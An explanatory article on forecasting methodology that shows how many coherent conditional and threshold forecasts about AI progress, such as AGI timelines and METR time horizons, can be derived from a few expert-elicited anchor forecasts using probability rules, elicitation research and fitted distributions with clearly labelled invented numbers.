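# Generating many coherent conditional forecasts about AI from a few elicited anchor forecasts

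## What is an anchor forecast, and why derive other forecasts from it?

People who plan for advances in artificial intelligence often want to know how likely AI systems are to reach some level of ability by some year, and how much that probability would change if something else happened first. They usually get these probabilities by putting precisely worded questions to an expert or a panel. Careful answers take time, and planners have far more questions than any panel can answer. They can instead ask for a few forecasts and compute the others from them, using the rules of probability and, where those rules do not settle the answer, a model with its own assumptions. An *anchor forecast* is a probability or quantile that came directly from an expert or panel. (A quantile is the value that a quantity has a stated probability of falling below; the median is the 50% quantile.) A *derived forecast*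 is one computed from anchors.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from which others can be derived. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked a standing panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert answered 80%. Panellists then gave the year in which they expected this to happen, supposing that it happens at all. The median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance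 by 2065.

To get the chance of AGI by 2050 without the supposition, multiply:

P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40.

The same multiplication gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%, therefore falls between 2050 and 2065. The institute's heading gives the median as 2050 but omits the condition. A reader who took it literally would put the chance of AGI by 2050 ten percentage points too high. If the chance rises linearly between 2050 and 2065, the unconditional median is about 2057. No panellist forecast a linear rise, so this estimate rests on an added assumption, while the 40% for 2050 requires only multiplication.

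Even the 40% is only an approximation, because both inputs are panel medians. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three panellists give 95%, 80% and 30% for AGI before 2100, and 50%, 20% and 90% for its arrival by 2050 if it arrives before 2100. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But the panellists' own products are 47.5%, 16% and 27%, and the median of those is 27%. Multiplying each panellist's answers before taking the median avoids this discrepancy, but it requires the individual answers. If only the medians are published, 40% approximates the median panellist's view, and its accuracy depends on whether the people who gave high answers to one question also gave high answers to the other.

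The word "anchor" has two other uses in forecasting. In psychology, anchoring is the bias in which a number someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it, even if the number is irrelevant. An expert's anchor forecast can suffer from this bias, for example if the question mentions a year, but it isn't named after the bias. "Biological anchors" is a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra for forecasting when transformative AI might arrive. Its anchors are biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs, rather than people's judgements about the future, and it uses them to estimate how much computation such a system would need. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* contrasts it with a similar model from the research group Epoch, which bases its estimate on scaling laws, the regularities that link an AI system's performance to the computation used to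 train it.

### Threshold forecasts and the time horizon

A *threshold forecast* is the probability that a quantity will be at or above a stated level by a stated date. For AI capabilities, the quantity is often the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

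METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how time horizons are measured. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful completion times as each task's length. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates instead. An AI agent then makes six independent attempts at every task, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% time horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

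The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people; agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and the rate on individual tasks varies widely. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so METR warns against treating the horizon as a measure of all intellectual work.

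The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about this measure too. The median expert expected the longest 80% horizon achieved by the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, and gave a 50% chance that some model would reach 8 hours by 2030. Both answers are quantiles, for which the researcher fixes the probability and asks for the level or the date. They convert directly into threshold forecasts, for which the researcher fixes the level and the date and asks for the probability. The converted forecasts are 50% for at least 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and 50% for at least 8 hours by 2030.

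A forecast of METR's time horizon can be scored only as reliably as METR can measure that horizon. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks, so a forecast about a 100-hour horizon could not then be scored reliably. METR's later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), came out that November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a story from MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. The new tasks help with measuring long horizons, but they also mean that someone who gave a forecast in May may have had a somewhat different quantity in mind from the one METR measures now.

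### Conditional forecasts and the joint distribution

A *conditional forecast* is the probability of one event assuming that another occurs. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, explain that planners want these because an official who hears only that an event has a 20% chance does not know whether a given course of action would change that chance. They recommend asking how AI timelines shift under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. They also suggest signs that should prompt a government to revisit its assumptions, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own and the automation of more than half of AI research.

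Two events modelled loosely on those signs will do for a worked example, in which **all the numbers are invented**. Call the first event H: by the end of 2028, some AI system has an 80% time horizon of at least 100 hours. Call the second R: by the end of 2029, AI systems do more than half of the research work at some leading AI company. An expert gives three anchors. The chance of H is 60%. The chance of R is 50% if H happens and 10% if it does not. Those three numbers fix the probability of every combination:

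| | R happens | R does not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H happens | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| H does not happen | 4% | 36% | 40% |
| Total | 34% | 66% | 100% |

The four inner cells are the *joint distribution* of the two events. The totals in the right-hand column are the *marginal distribution* of H, its probabilities regardless of R, and the totals in the bottom row are the marginal distribution of R. We can calculate every conditional forecast about the pair from the inner cells. For instance, the probability of H if R happens is 30 divided by 34, or about 88%, even though nobody asked the expert for that forecast.

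The marginal probabilities alone, 60% for H and 34% for R, would not have determined the chance that both happen, which could be anything from 0 to 34%. If the events were independent, it would be 0.60 × 0.34, or about 20%. The expert's answers imply a higher chance, 30%, because the expert thinks H makes R more likely.

R is more likely given H, but this is a conditional forecast, which is weaker than a claim about causes. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* splits an American election and the state of the economy into the same four combinations. A bad economy in 2027 may be more likely if the Democrats win in 2026, because an economy already in trouble would help them win and then persist. Similarly, a surge of investment could cause both H and R. A planner who treats the difference between 50% and 10% as the effect of H on R, and tries to delay R by delaying H, may not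 succeed.

### The rules that link forecasts

Four rules do most of the work in deriving one forecast from another.

| Rule | Statement | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | P(not A) = 1 − P(A) | The chance that H does not happen is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A) | The chance of both H and R is 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Total probability | P(B) = P(A) × P(B if A) + P(not A) × P(B if not A) | The chance of R is 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.34 |
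| Monotonicity | If A cannot happen without B, P(A) is at most P(B) | A 200-hour horizon by the end of 2028 has a chance of at most 0.60 |

The AGI calculation used the conjunction rule. AGI by 2050 implies AGI before 2100, so the probability of AGI by 2050 is the probability of AGI before 2100 multiplied by the probability that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives before 2100.

Monotonicity matters most for threshold forecasts, where the probability of reaching a level can never rise as the level goes up or fall as the deadline moves later. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel medians for the 80% horizon therefore imply that a horizon of at least 8 hours by the end of 2026 had at most a 50% chance, and that one of at least 3.4 hours by 2030 had at least a 50% chance. Unlike in the multiplication above, panel medians are safe to use here, because if every panellist rates one event no likelier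 than another, the medians keep that order. The deadline rule holds if the question is whether a level has *ever* been reached, but it can fail if the question is whether the level is met on the deadline itself. For example, the share of research that AI systems do at a company could rise above half and drop back. Even a published record can be revised down, since measurements can contain errors like the one METR corrected in March 2026.

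Total probability can also help people find out what they think. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025), an expert starts by giving some ultimate event U a 10% chance. The expert then estimates how likely a related event O is, and how likely U would be with and without O. Together, these estimates imply a 13% chance of U, which conflicts with the expert's original 10%. (For example, a 20% chance of O, with U at 45% if O happens and 5% if not, gives 13%.)

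A set of forecasts has *coherence* if a single joint distribution could produce all of them. Those two answers are not coherent, because no distribution gives U both 10% and 13%. The three anchors in the invented example are coherent whatever values the expert picks, because any three probabilities for those questions fill in a table. Adding a fourth answer can make the set incoherent. If the expert, asked directly about R, says 25%, no table will fit, since the other three answers require 34%. Molly does not make such answers agree when judging how much a question matters, because a change in the forecast for U after thinking about O is a sign that O is informative. A planner who needs one usable set of numbers has to find the conflict with a *consistency check*, a test of whether particular forecasts obey one of the rules, and then choose one of the two figures.

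Coherent forecasts can still be badly wrong. Somebody who gives H and R a 1% chance each and treats them as independent breaks no rule, but the outcomes in 2029 may show that those probabilities were far too low. The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 40% scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 if the event happens and (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 if it does not. A forecaster who says 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Forecasters average the score over many questions, because a single outcome is little evidence of whether 40% was a sensible forecast.

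Forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is 40%, stating 40% gives an expected score of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24, while stating 50% gives 0.25 and stating 20% gives 0.28. Molly dislikes the Brier score but concedes that it often differs little in practice from the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to whatever actually happened. The two scores differ on confident mistakes, for which the Brier score can be no worse than 1 but the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

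### Why nobody asks for the whole set

Two events needed three numbers. Ten yes/no events have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, whose probabilities must add up to 1, so a full joint distribution takes 1,023 numbers. At ten minutes each, a single expert would need about 170 hours. Astral Codex Ten calls it "crazy" to ask people for that many branches, and says that hiring a team of superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) for a problem costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. With AI forecasters, asking for all these numbers might only raise the bill somewhat, but their conditional forecasts might not be any good.

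Asking about pairs only is cheaper, but not cheap. Fourteen variables make 14 × 13 ÷ 2 = 91 pairs, and knowing how each pair moves together still leaves open what happens when three or more of them combine. Threshold forecasts multiply in their own way. A planner who wants 20 levels of the time horizon at 10 dates wants 200 probabilities for that one quantity. If the planner also wants to know how each changes should R happen, that is another 200. (The 200 for the case where R does not happen then follow from total probability, given the chance of R.)

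Forecasts also go out of date. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on April 20, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, close to what the median expert expected for the end of the year. Nobody will ask a panel 200 questions again after each such release, but it is at least possible to ask again for two or three anchors and recompute the rest. Computing the forecasts from a single joint distribution also prevents the contradictions that would very probably appear among 200 separate answers.

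Deriving more forecasts from the anchors does not add evidence. Two hundred forecasts derived from three anchors are based only on what the expert knew when giving three answers and on the model's assumptions, and they inherit any distortion from how the researcher worded the questions. In AI forecasting, those distortions can be large. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. They also report that framing alone can move estimates by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. A planner who combines two anchors labelled "AGI" from different surveys may therefore be combining forecasts about different events, and checking them against the rules of probability won't reveal the mismatch if the numbers happen to be consistent.

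## Which anchors should be elicited, and how?

A planner who can ask a panel of experts only a few questions wants each one to be about something the experts know and to have an answer that anyone can check later. Many of the derived forecasts should also depend on that answer. It is hard to meet all three criteria at once, because the event that matters most to the planner is often vague, and making it precise can turn it into a different event.

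McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Conditional Trees* when they turned experts' rough ideas about warning signs into forecasting questions for the Forecasting Research Institute. They considered several wordings for each idea, looking at how much effort each would require from a forecaster and whether the question could resolve "yes" when the feared event had not happened, or "no" when it had. One idea was that AI systems might shut people out of ordinary life. The finished question resolves "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year, keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or do any of several other listed things. Event R in the invented example would need similar work, because "more than half of the research work" could refer to hours, tasks or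 spending.

Experts who know a subject well can also be unable to answer some questions about it. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reports that experts in the nuclear sector refused to estimate certain model coefficients directly. Analysts can instead ask about observable quantities and work back to the coefficients. For example, to model how a plume spreads in the air, they ask how wide it will be at several distances downwind. Someone modelling time horizons could likewise ask an expert for the longest horizon at the end of 2027 and at the end of 2029, and compute the growth rate from the two answers.

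Anchors should also not repeat each other. If an expert has put the chance of a 100-hour horizon by the end of 2028 at 60%, asking about 110 hours will yield a slightly lower number and little else. The planner would learn more from a question about 10 hours, or about R.

### Asking for a probability, a date or a level

There are three ways to ask for the same point on an expert's curve. The table shows them for event H, to which the invented expert gives a 60% chance.

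| The researcher fixes | The expert supplies | Answer that agrees with 60% for H |
|---|---|---|
| Level and date | The chance of a horizon of at least 100 hours by the end of 2028 | 60% |
| Level and probability | The date by which a 100-hour horizon has a 60% chance | The end of 2028 |
| Date and probability | The length that the longest horizon has a 60% chance of reaching by the end of 2028 | 100 hours |

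The last two answers are quantiles, one of a date and one of a level. Groups of experts don't give matching answers to all three questions, though a perfectly coherent expert would. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each time, it asked half of them for the probability of a milestone within a fixed number of years, and the other half for the number of years until the milestone had a fixed probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw medians for 2023.

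| Milestone | Median answer when asked for years | Median answer when asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| For any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

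For the milestone about tasks, asking for a probability instead of a date moves the forecast of a 50% chance from 20 years away to 40, and lowers the chance within 20 years from 50% to 30%. Asking for probabilities gives later forecasts throughout the survey, and for some milestones the difference is larger than most of the disagreement between respondents. When AI Impacts asked for the probability that retail sales work would be automated by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Of the researchers who were instead asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

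Each respondent saw only one form of the question, so checking one person's answers for consistency would not find the problem. No one can yet say which form gives better forecasts of full automation, because neither milestone has been reached. A planner could give the same expert both forms and ask them to reconcile their answers, or split the panel between the two forms and report both results. Using one form for some anchors and the other for the rest is riskier, because differences caused by the wording would then look like differences between the events.

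The two forms also go wrong in different ways. When people name dates, a few name extremely distant ones. The mean answer for a 10% chance of automating every occupation was about 508,000 years, against a median of 40, so an analyst has to use medians. When people give probabilities, many choose 0% or 100%. The median chance of automating every occupation within ten years was 0%, and an analyst can't tell whether the respondents meant one in a hundred or one in a million. Asking about dates for which the experts are uncertain of the outcome will produce more useful answers. Fitting a curve to two or three such answers is often enough to sketch the whole distribution for a single quantity.

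### Asking how two quantities move together

Dependence is harder to ask about. Take two quantities related to H and R: the longest time horizon at the end of 2028, and the share of research that AI systems do at some leading company at the end of 2029. The expert first gives a median for each. The researcher can then ask for

- a conditional probability: if the horizon turns out above its median, how likely is the research share to be above its median too?
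- a joint probability: how likely are both to be above their medians?
- a *quadrant probability*: how likely are both to fall on the same side of their medians, whether above or below?
- a correlation, a number from −1 to 1, with 0 for quantities that show no tendency to rise or fall together.

With medians, the first three answers determine one another. If an expert gives 70% for the conditional probability (again an invented number), the joint probability must be 35%, because the horizon has a 50% chance of exceeding its median, and the quadrant probability must be 70%. For independent quantities the answers would be 50%, 25% and 50%. Converting to a correlation takes an assumption about the shape of the joint distribution. If it is bivariate normal, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve, then

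correlation = sin(π × (quadrant probability − 0.5)),

which gives about 0.59 for a quadrant probability of 70%.

Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, compared six ways of asking people how two variables are related, in two experiments. Asking for the correlation worked best. It was the most accurate method, its answers varied least, it did not tend to produce mathematically impossible sets of answers, and participants found it less difficult than the alternatives. Experience with the variables helped somewhat, and so did training in the method. Werner and colleagues report that conditional probabilities came fourth of the six for accuracy and were among the worst for coherence. Joint probabilities were the least accurate and often implied correlations outside the possible range. A method based on *concordance* did reasonably well. For height and weight, it means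 asking how likely the taller of two people is to be the heavier as well. This method needs a population to draw pairs from, which forecasts about a single year such as 2028 don't have.

Those participants were MBA students with some statistical training, and they judged pairs that can be checked against data, such as height and weight, or a stock and its index. Other researchers cited in the review consider direct estimates of correlation unreliable, and two of them found that even trained statisticians had difficulty estimating correlations from a scatterplot. In a later comparison, 14 experts assessed a model of air pollution in Alabama. The three most accurate had given correlations directly, but conditional probabilities did better when the researchers averaged performance by technique and model. The experts had worked with different versions of the model, so the researchers drew no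 firm conclusion.

For AI forecasts, the evidence favours asking for a correlation when both quantities are continuous and the experts are used to statistics, as many AI researchers are. Clemen and Reilly (1999) build joint distributions from marginal distributions and correlations using a *copula*, the part of a joint distribution that describes how quantities move together. They write that this approach depends fundamentally on experts assessing correlations reliably. The quadrant probability is also worth trying. Werner and colleagues recommend it because it is easy to interpret and does not change when a quantity is measured on another scale, such as the logarithm of hours.

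For H and R themselves, which are yes/no events, the planner needs the conditional probabilities. A researcher can make these easier to estimate by showing the expert the full table of joint probabilities. The decision analysts Moskowitz and Sarin found that people gave incoherent conditional probabilities, but did much better when given such a table. The invented expert who answers 60%, 50% and 10% could check whether the table's 4% chance of R without H seems right.

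Eliciting the same anchor in more than one way also helps. Clemen and colleagues found that averaging one person's estimates from several methods can improve accuracy, and Winkler and Clemen (2004) report that adding experts and adding methods both help, with diminishing returns. An expert who gives a correlation of 0.59 but a conditional probability of 60%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.31, has not settled on a view. The average of the two correlations, 0.45, is probably a better anchor than either.

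### Choosing questions by their value of information

*Value of information* measures how much someone expects their forecast of one event to improve if they learn whether another event happened. In the invented example, an expert who doesn't know whether H will happen gives R a 34% chance and expects a Brier score of 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.224. If the expert first learned whether H would happen, the forecast for R would have a 60% chance of becoming 50%, with an expected score of 0.25, and a 40% chance of becoming 10%, with an expected score of 0.09. The average is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.186. Learning this would therefore reduce the expected error by about 17%.

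McCaslin and colleagues use the logarithmic score instead. They divide the expected improvement by the most that any information could provide, which is what learning the answer to the main question would provide. H scores about 15% on this measure. An event that has only a 2% chance but would raise the forecast for R from 34% to 95% scores about 3%, because it will almost certainly not happen and its absence would hardly change the forecast.

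This score should be used with caution when picking anchors. It measures how much it would help to know that H had happened, which nobody will know before the end of 2028, rather than how much it helps to hear an expert's probability for H today. The two are related, since an event that has no bearing on R has no value by either measure. But if the panel already agrees about the chance of H, asking again adds little, however high H scores.

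### The conditional-trees study

McCaslin and colleagues used value of information to test a way of finding good questions. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a world population below 5,000) by 2100. They then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would change this probability a lot, usually working through three successive dates. The chain of events and revised probabilities formed a *conditional tree*. Staff turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions.

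Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each of the 75. They later spent about 20 minutes each on a shortlist, estimating the chance of the event and the chance of extinction if it happened. When an answer broke the rules of probability (for example, when the product of these two chances exceeded the overall chance of extinction), the survey software prompted them to revise it.

The superforecasters also rated popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 interview questions that they rated in full scored higher than every platform question. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average (p = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070, they scored eleven times as high, but with so few questions and raters the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

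The absolute scores were low. The best question, about AI systems unintentionally killing more than a million people and the world failing to respond effectively, scored 6.3% of the maximum. The best platform question scored 0.3%. One person could also change an average a lot. The question about AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life scored 3.6%, mainly because it scored 25% on one superforecaster's forecasts. This person thought the event only 0.5% likely but would have raised the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it occurred. The question scored well despite the event being so unlikely because the event accounted for half of this person's extinction risk (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%). The other superforecasters thought the event much more likely and on average hardly changed their forecasts. Without this question, the 2030 average would still be roughly seven times that of the platform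 questions.

The comparison was not demanding, however, because people on the platforms choose questions that interest them, and nobody had selected the popular ones for what they reveal about extinction. The scores also depend on forecasters' predictions of how they would change their forecasts on hearing the news, and those predictions can't be checked until questions begin to resolve in 2030.

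How informative a question is also depends on who is answering. Eleven experts each rated a few of the shortlisted questions. On average, they put the chance of extinction at 17%, compared with the superforecasters' 0.25%. Of the 2030 questions, one about AI systems buying goods and services on their own ranked last among superforecasters and second among experts. It was on the shortlist only because the researchers had drawn it at random from the questions that did badly in the quick first round. Quick filtering may therefore discard questions that the experts would have found useful.

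Seven of the superforecasters also gave a probability for each of the 16 combinations of four events, and the chance of extinction given that combination, which is close to what the previous section called impractical. A spreadsheet showed them the overall chance of extinction that their answers implied. Five kept their earlier overall forecast, but one went from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers could not tell whether the exercise or the events of the intervening months had changed these two forecasters' minds. They describe the task as labour-intensive and did not give it to the experts.

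The researchers suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future work. They also noticed that interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events over duller, more likely ones. A duller event will usually score higher, unless the dramatic one accounts for much of the total risk, as it did for the superforecaster above.

### Asking about hypothetical measurements

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions about the results of future AI evaluations. They surveyed ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting. The main question was whether AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029. They measured progress by *effective compute*, which combines growth in computation with improvements in algorithms. For example, doubling the computation used to train a model, and using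 algorithms that need half as much for the same performance, increases effective compute fourfold. The event happens if effective compute grows by at least as large a factor in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When asked to suppose that AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts gave a median of 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. The gap between the groups fell from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters' median rose. METR concludes that such a measurement would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration, though with so few participants the medians could easily have come out differently. Oddly, the experts' median barely changed. A single coherent forecaster's probability would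 stay the same only if the condition were irrelevant or already nearly certain, but a group's median can stay the same while individual forecasts move in both directions.

Both groups thought they would learn little from a score above human level on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many of them already expected AI systems to reach it by 2027. If someone gives an event a 90% chance, learning that it happened can multiply another forecast by at most 1/0.9, which would raise a 20% forecast to about 22%. Learning that the expected score had *not* arrived could change the forecast much more. So for evaluation results, it is worth eliciting a forecast for each outcome, like the invented expert's 50% and 10%.

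The pilot also asked about four extreme events in society, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' medians were above 18% for every event and the superforecasters' below 0.5%. The gap remained when both groups supposed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, partly because they understood the condition differently. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were divided about that. Conditions therefore need to be worded as carefully as events.

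### Repeating questions with a standing panel

All of these surveys were taken once or at long intervals. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is meant to track how expectations change. It started in June 2025 with 60 superforecasters, 1,400 members of the public, and more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. The institute sends them a new set of questions every month and plans to continue for three years. The first three sets covered general AI progress, scientific discovery, and AI adoption and its social effects. Returning to the same people makes it easier to tell whether a forecast moved because they changed their minds or because different people answered.

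Its questions mostly name calendar dates, such as the end of 2030. AI Impacts instead counts years from each survey, so "within ten years" meant 2032 in its 2022 survey and 2033 in its 2023 survey. Comparing those two answers requires fitting a curve. With a fixed date, a planner can compare old and new answers directly.

Forecasters on the panel also explain their answers in writing, and some questions are open-ended. The institute once asked what cognitive limitations AI systems would have, collected the most common replies, and used them to write a forecasting question for the next round. Finding questions this way takes less work than hour-long interviews, although nobody has compared the value of information of the questions the two methods produce.

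An analyst can easily mistake another kind of answer for an anchor, as happened with one of the panel's questions. The institute described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one, in December 2030, as the closest match to reality. For the rapid scenario, the average expert answered 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. An expert would answer 23% if they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, but also if they saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose it and a 77% chance that nobody would. In the first case the expert thinks it almost impossible that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and in the second they give that a 23% chance, so the answer cannot go into a table of probabilities like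 the one for H and R.

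## How do two or three numbers become forecasts for every threshold and date?

A median and a 90% quantile leave the rest of an expert's forecast distribution unspecified. To fill it in, an analyst picks a family of curves, finds the curve in that family that passes through both anchors, and reads the other probabilities off it.

Suppose an expert is asked how long the longest time horizon will take to double, and gives a median of 4 months and a 90% quantile of 7 months. (**Both numbers are invented**, and they have nothing to do with the 60% chance of H.) A doubling time cannot be negative but could be several times the median, so a common choice is the *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. A lognormal has two parameters, and two quantiles determine them:

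- The centre is ln 4 = 1.386.
- The spread is (ln 7 − ln 4) ÷ 1.282 = 0.437, because the 90% quantile of a bell curve lies 1.282 standard deviations above its median.

On a log scale, 6 months is (ln 6 − ln 4) ÷ 0.437 = 0.93 standard deviations above the median of 4 months. About 82% of a bell curve lies below that point, so the chance that the doubling time is at most 6 months is about 82%.

Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* fits a distribution in this way for one of its inputs, the amount of an AI model's output that a judge must read to tell it reliably from a human expert's. An internal poll produced an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Epoch used a lognormal with that interval. If the ends are the 10% and 90% quantiles, the median is about 21,000 tokens, and there is a 20% chance that the judge needs more than 100,000.

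The choice of family matters less between the anchors than beyond them. A gamma distribution, another two-parameter curve for positive quantities, can also have a median of 4 months and a 90% quantile of 7. The gamma and the lognormal both give an 82% chance of a doubling time of at most 6 months, but for at most 2 months the gamma gives 10% and the lognormal 6%. Both curves fit the expert's two answers equally well, so a planner who cares about very fast progress should ask for a low quantile as well.

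### Fitting curves to a whole survey

A two-parameter curve usually cannot pass through three anchors. AI Impacts had this problem with its surveys of AI researchers, in which each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Its analysts fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's answers, then averaged the fitted probabilities for each year.

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that some of the individual fits were very bad. The analysts had fitted each curve by minimising the squared error in the probabilities, which penalises a miss of five percentage points equally at 99% and 50%, although the miss at 99% changes the odds far more. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which turned odds of 9 to 1 into several thousand to 1. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible curves that pass through all three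 points, and took the median probability for each year instead of the mean. He also pooled the question about automating all tasks with the one about automating all occupations.

| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

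(The survey's published median for occupations is 2116, slightly later than the figure in Adamczewski's comparison.)

The new curves had almost no effect on the aggregate, probably because most of the gamma fits were acceptable. Switching from the mean to the median mattered more, mainly for the early and late dates. On the occupations question, most respondents gave very low probabilities for 2040, but a minority gave high ones and pulled the mean up. Most considered full automation nearly certain by 2500, but a doubtful minority pulled the mean down, so the mean does not reach 80% until 2843. The change of method hardly moves the 50% date for either question alone, so the 2073 date in the last row comes mostly from pooling two questions that got very different answers.

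Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it partly because it gives the same curve whether the analyst takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. Another method, the geometric mean of the odds, gives more weight to extreme forecasts. If one forecast is 10% and the other drops from 1% to 0.1%, the geometric mean method's result drops from about 3.2% to about 1.0%, while the ordinary mean drops only from 5.5% to 5.05%. The geometric mean was unusable here because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the result 0%.

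The choice of curve still matters to a planner who has one expert and three anchors, because a bad fit changes the forecast directly. In a survey with hundreds of respondents, a bad fit for one of them has little effect on the total.

### Linking levels and dates

A fitted curve describes a single quantity, such as the longest horizon at the end of 2028. Fitting a separate curve for each date would require new anchors every time, and the curves might contradict each other. A trend model instead computes the horizon at every date from the same few parameters.

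It also makes questions about levels interchangeable with questions about dates, provided the quantity is a record that never falls. If the record first reaches 128 hours in month 10, it is still at least 128 hours in month 12. The probability that the record reaches 128 hours by month 12 is therefore the same as the probability that it is at least 128 hours at month 12.

A quantity that can fall, such as the share of research that AI systems do at a company, can reach a level before a deadline and be below it again on the deadline. If the quantity drifts up and down at random with no trend, the chance that it reaches some higher level by the deadline is about twice the chance that it is at or above that level on the deadline, because half of the paths that reach the level end up below it. An analyst who answers a "by 2029" question with a model's distribution for the end of 2029 could then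 give a probability about half as large as it should be.

### A worked example with doubling times

Suppose the record horizon is 16 hours at month 0 and doubles every D months. After t months it is

horizon = 16 × 2^(t/D) hours.

The only unknown is D, for which the invented expert gave a median of 4 months and a 90% quantile of 7. To find the chance of any threshold by any date:

1. Count the doublings. Going from 16 to 128 hours takes three, because 16 × 2³ = 128.
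2. Divide the time available by the number of doublings. To reach 128 hours by month 12, D must be at most 12 ÷ 3 = 4 months.
3. Read the chance of such a D off the fitted lognormal. Four months is the median, so the chance is 50%.

Reaching 128 hours by month 18 takes three doublings, so the doubling time D must be at most 6 months, which has a probability of 82%. Reaching 256 hours by then takes four doublings, so D must be at most 4.5 months (61%). Reaching 1,024 hours takes six, so D must be at most 3 months (26%). The same steps give probabilities for other thresholds and dates.

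| Threshold | By month 12 | By month 18 | By month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 hours | 82% | 97% | 99% |
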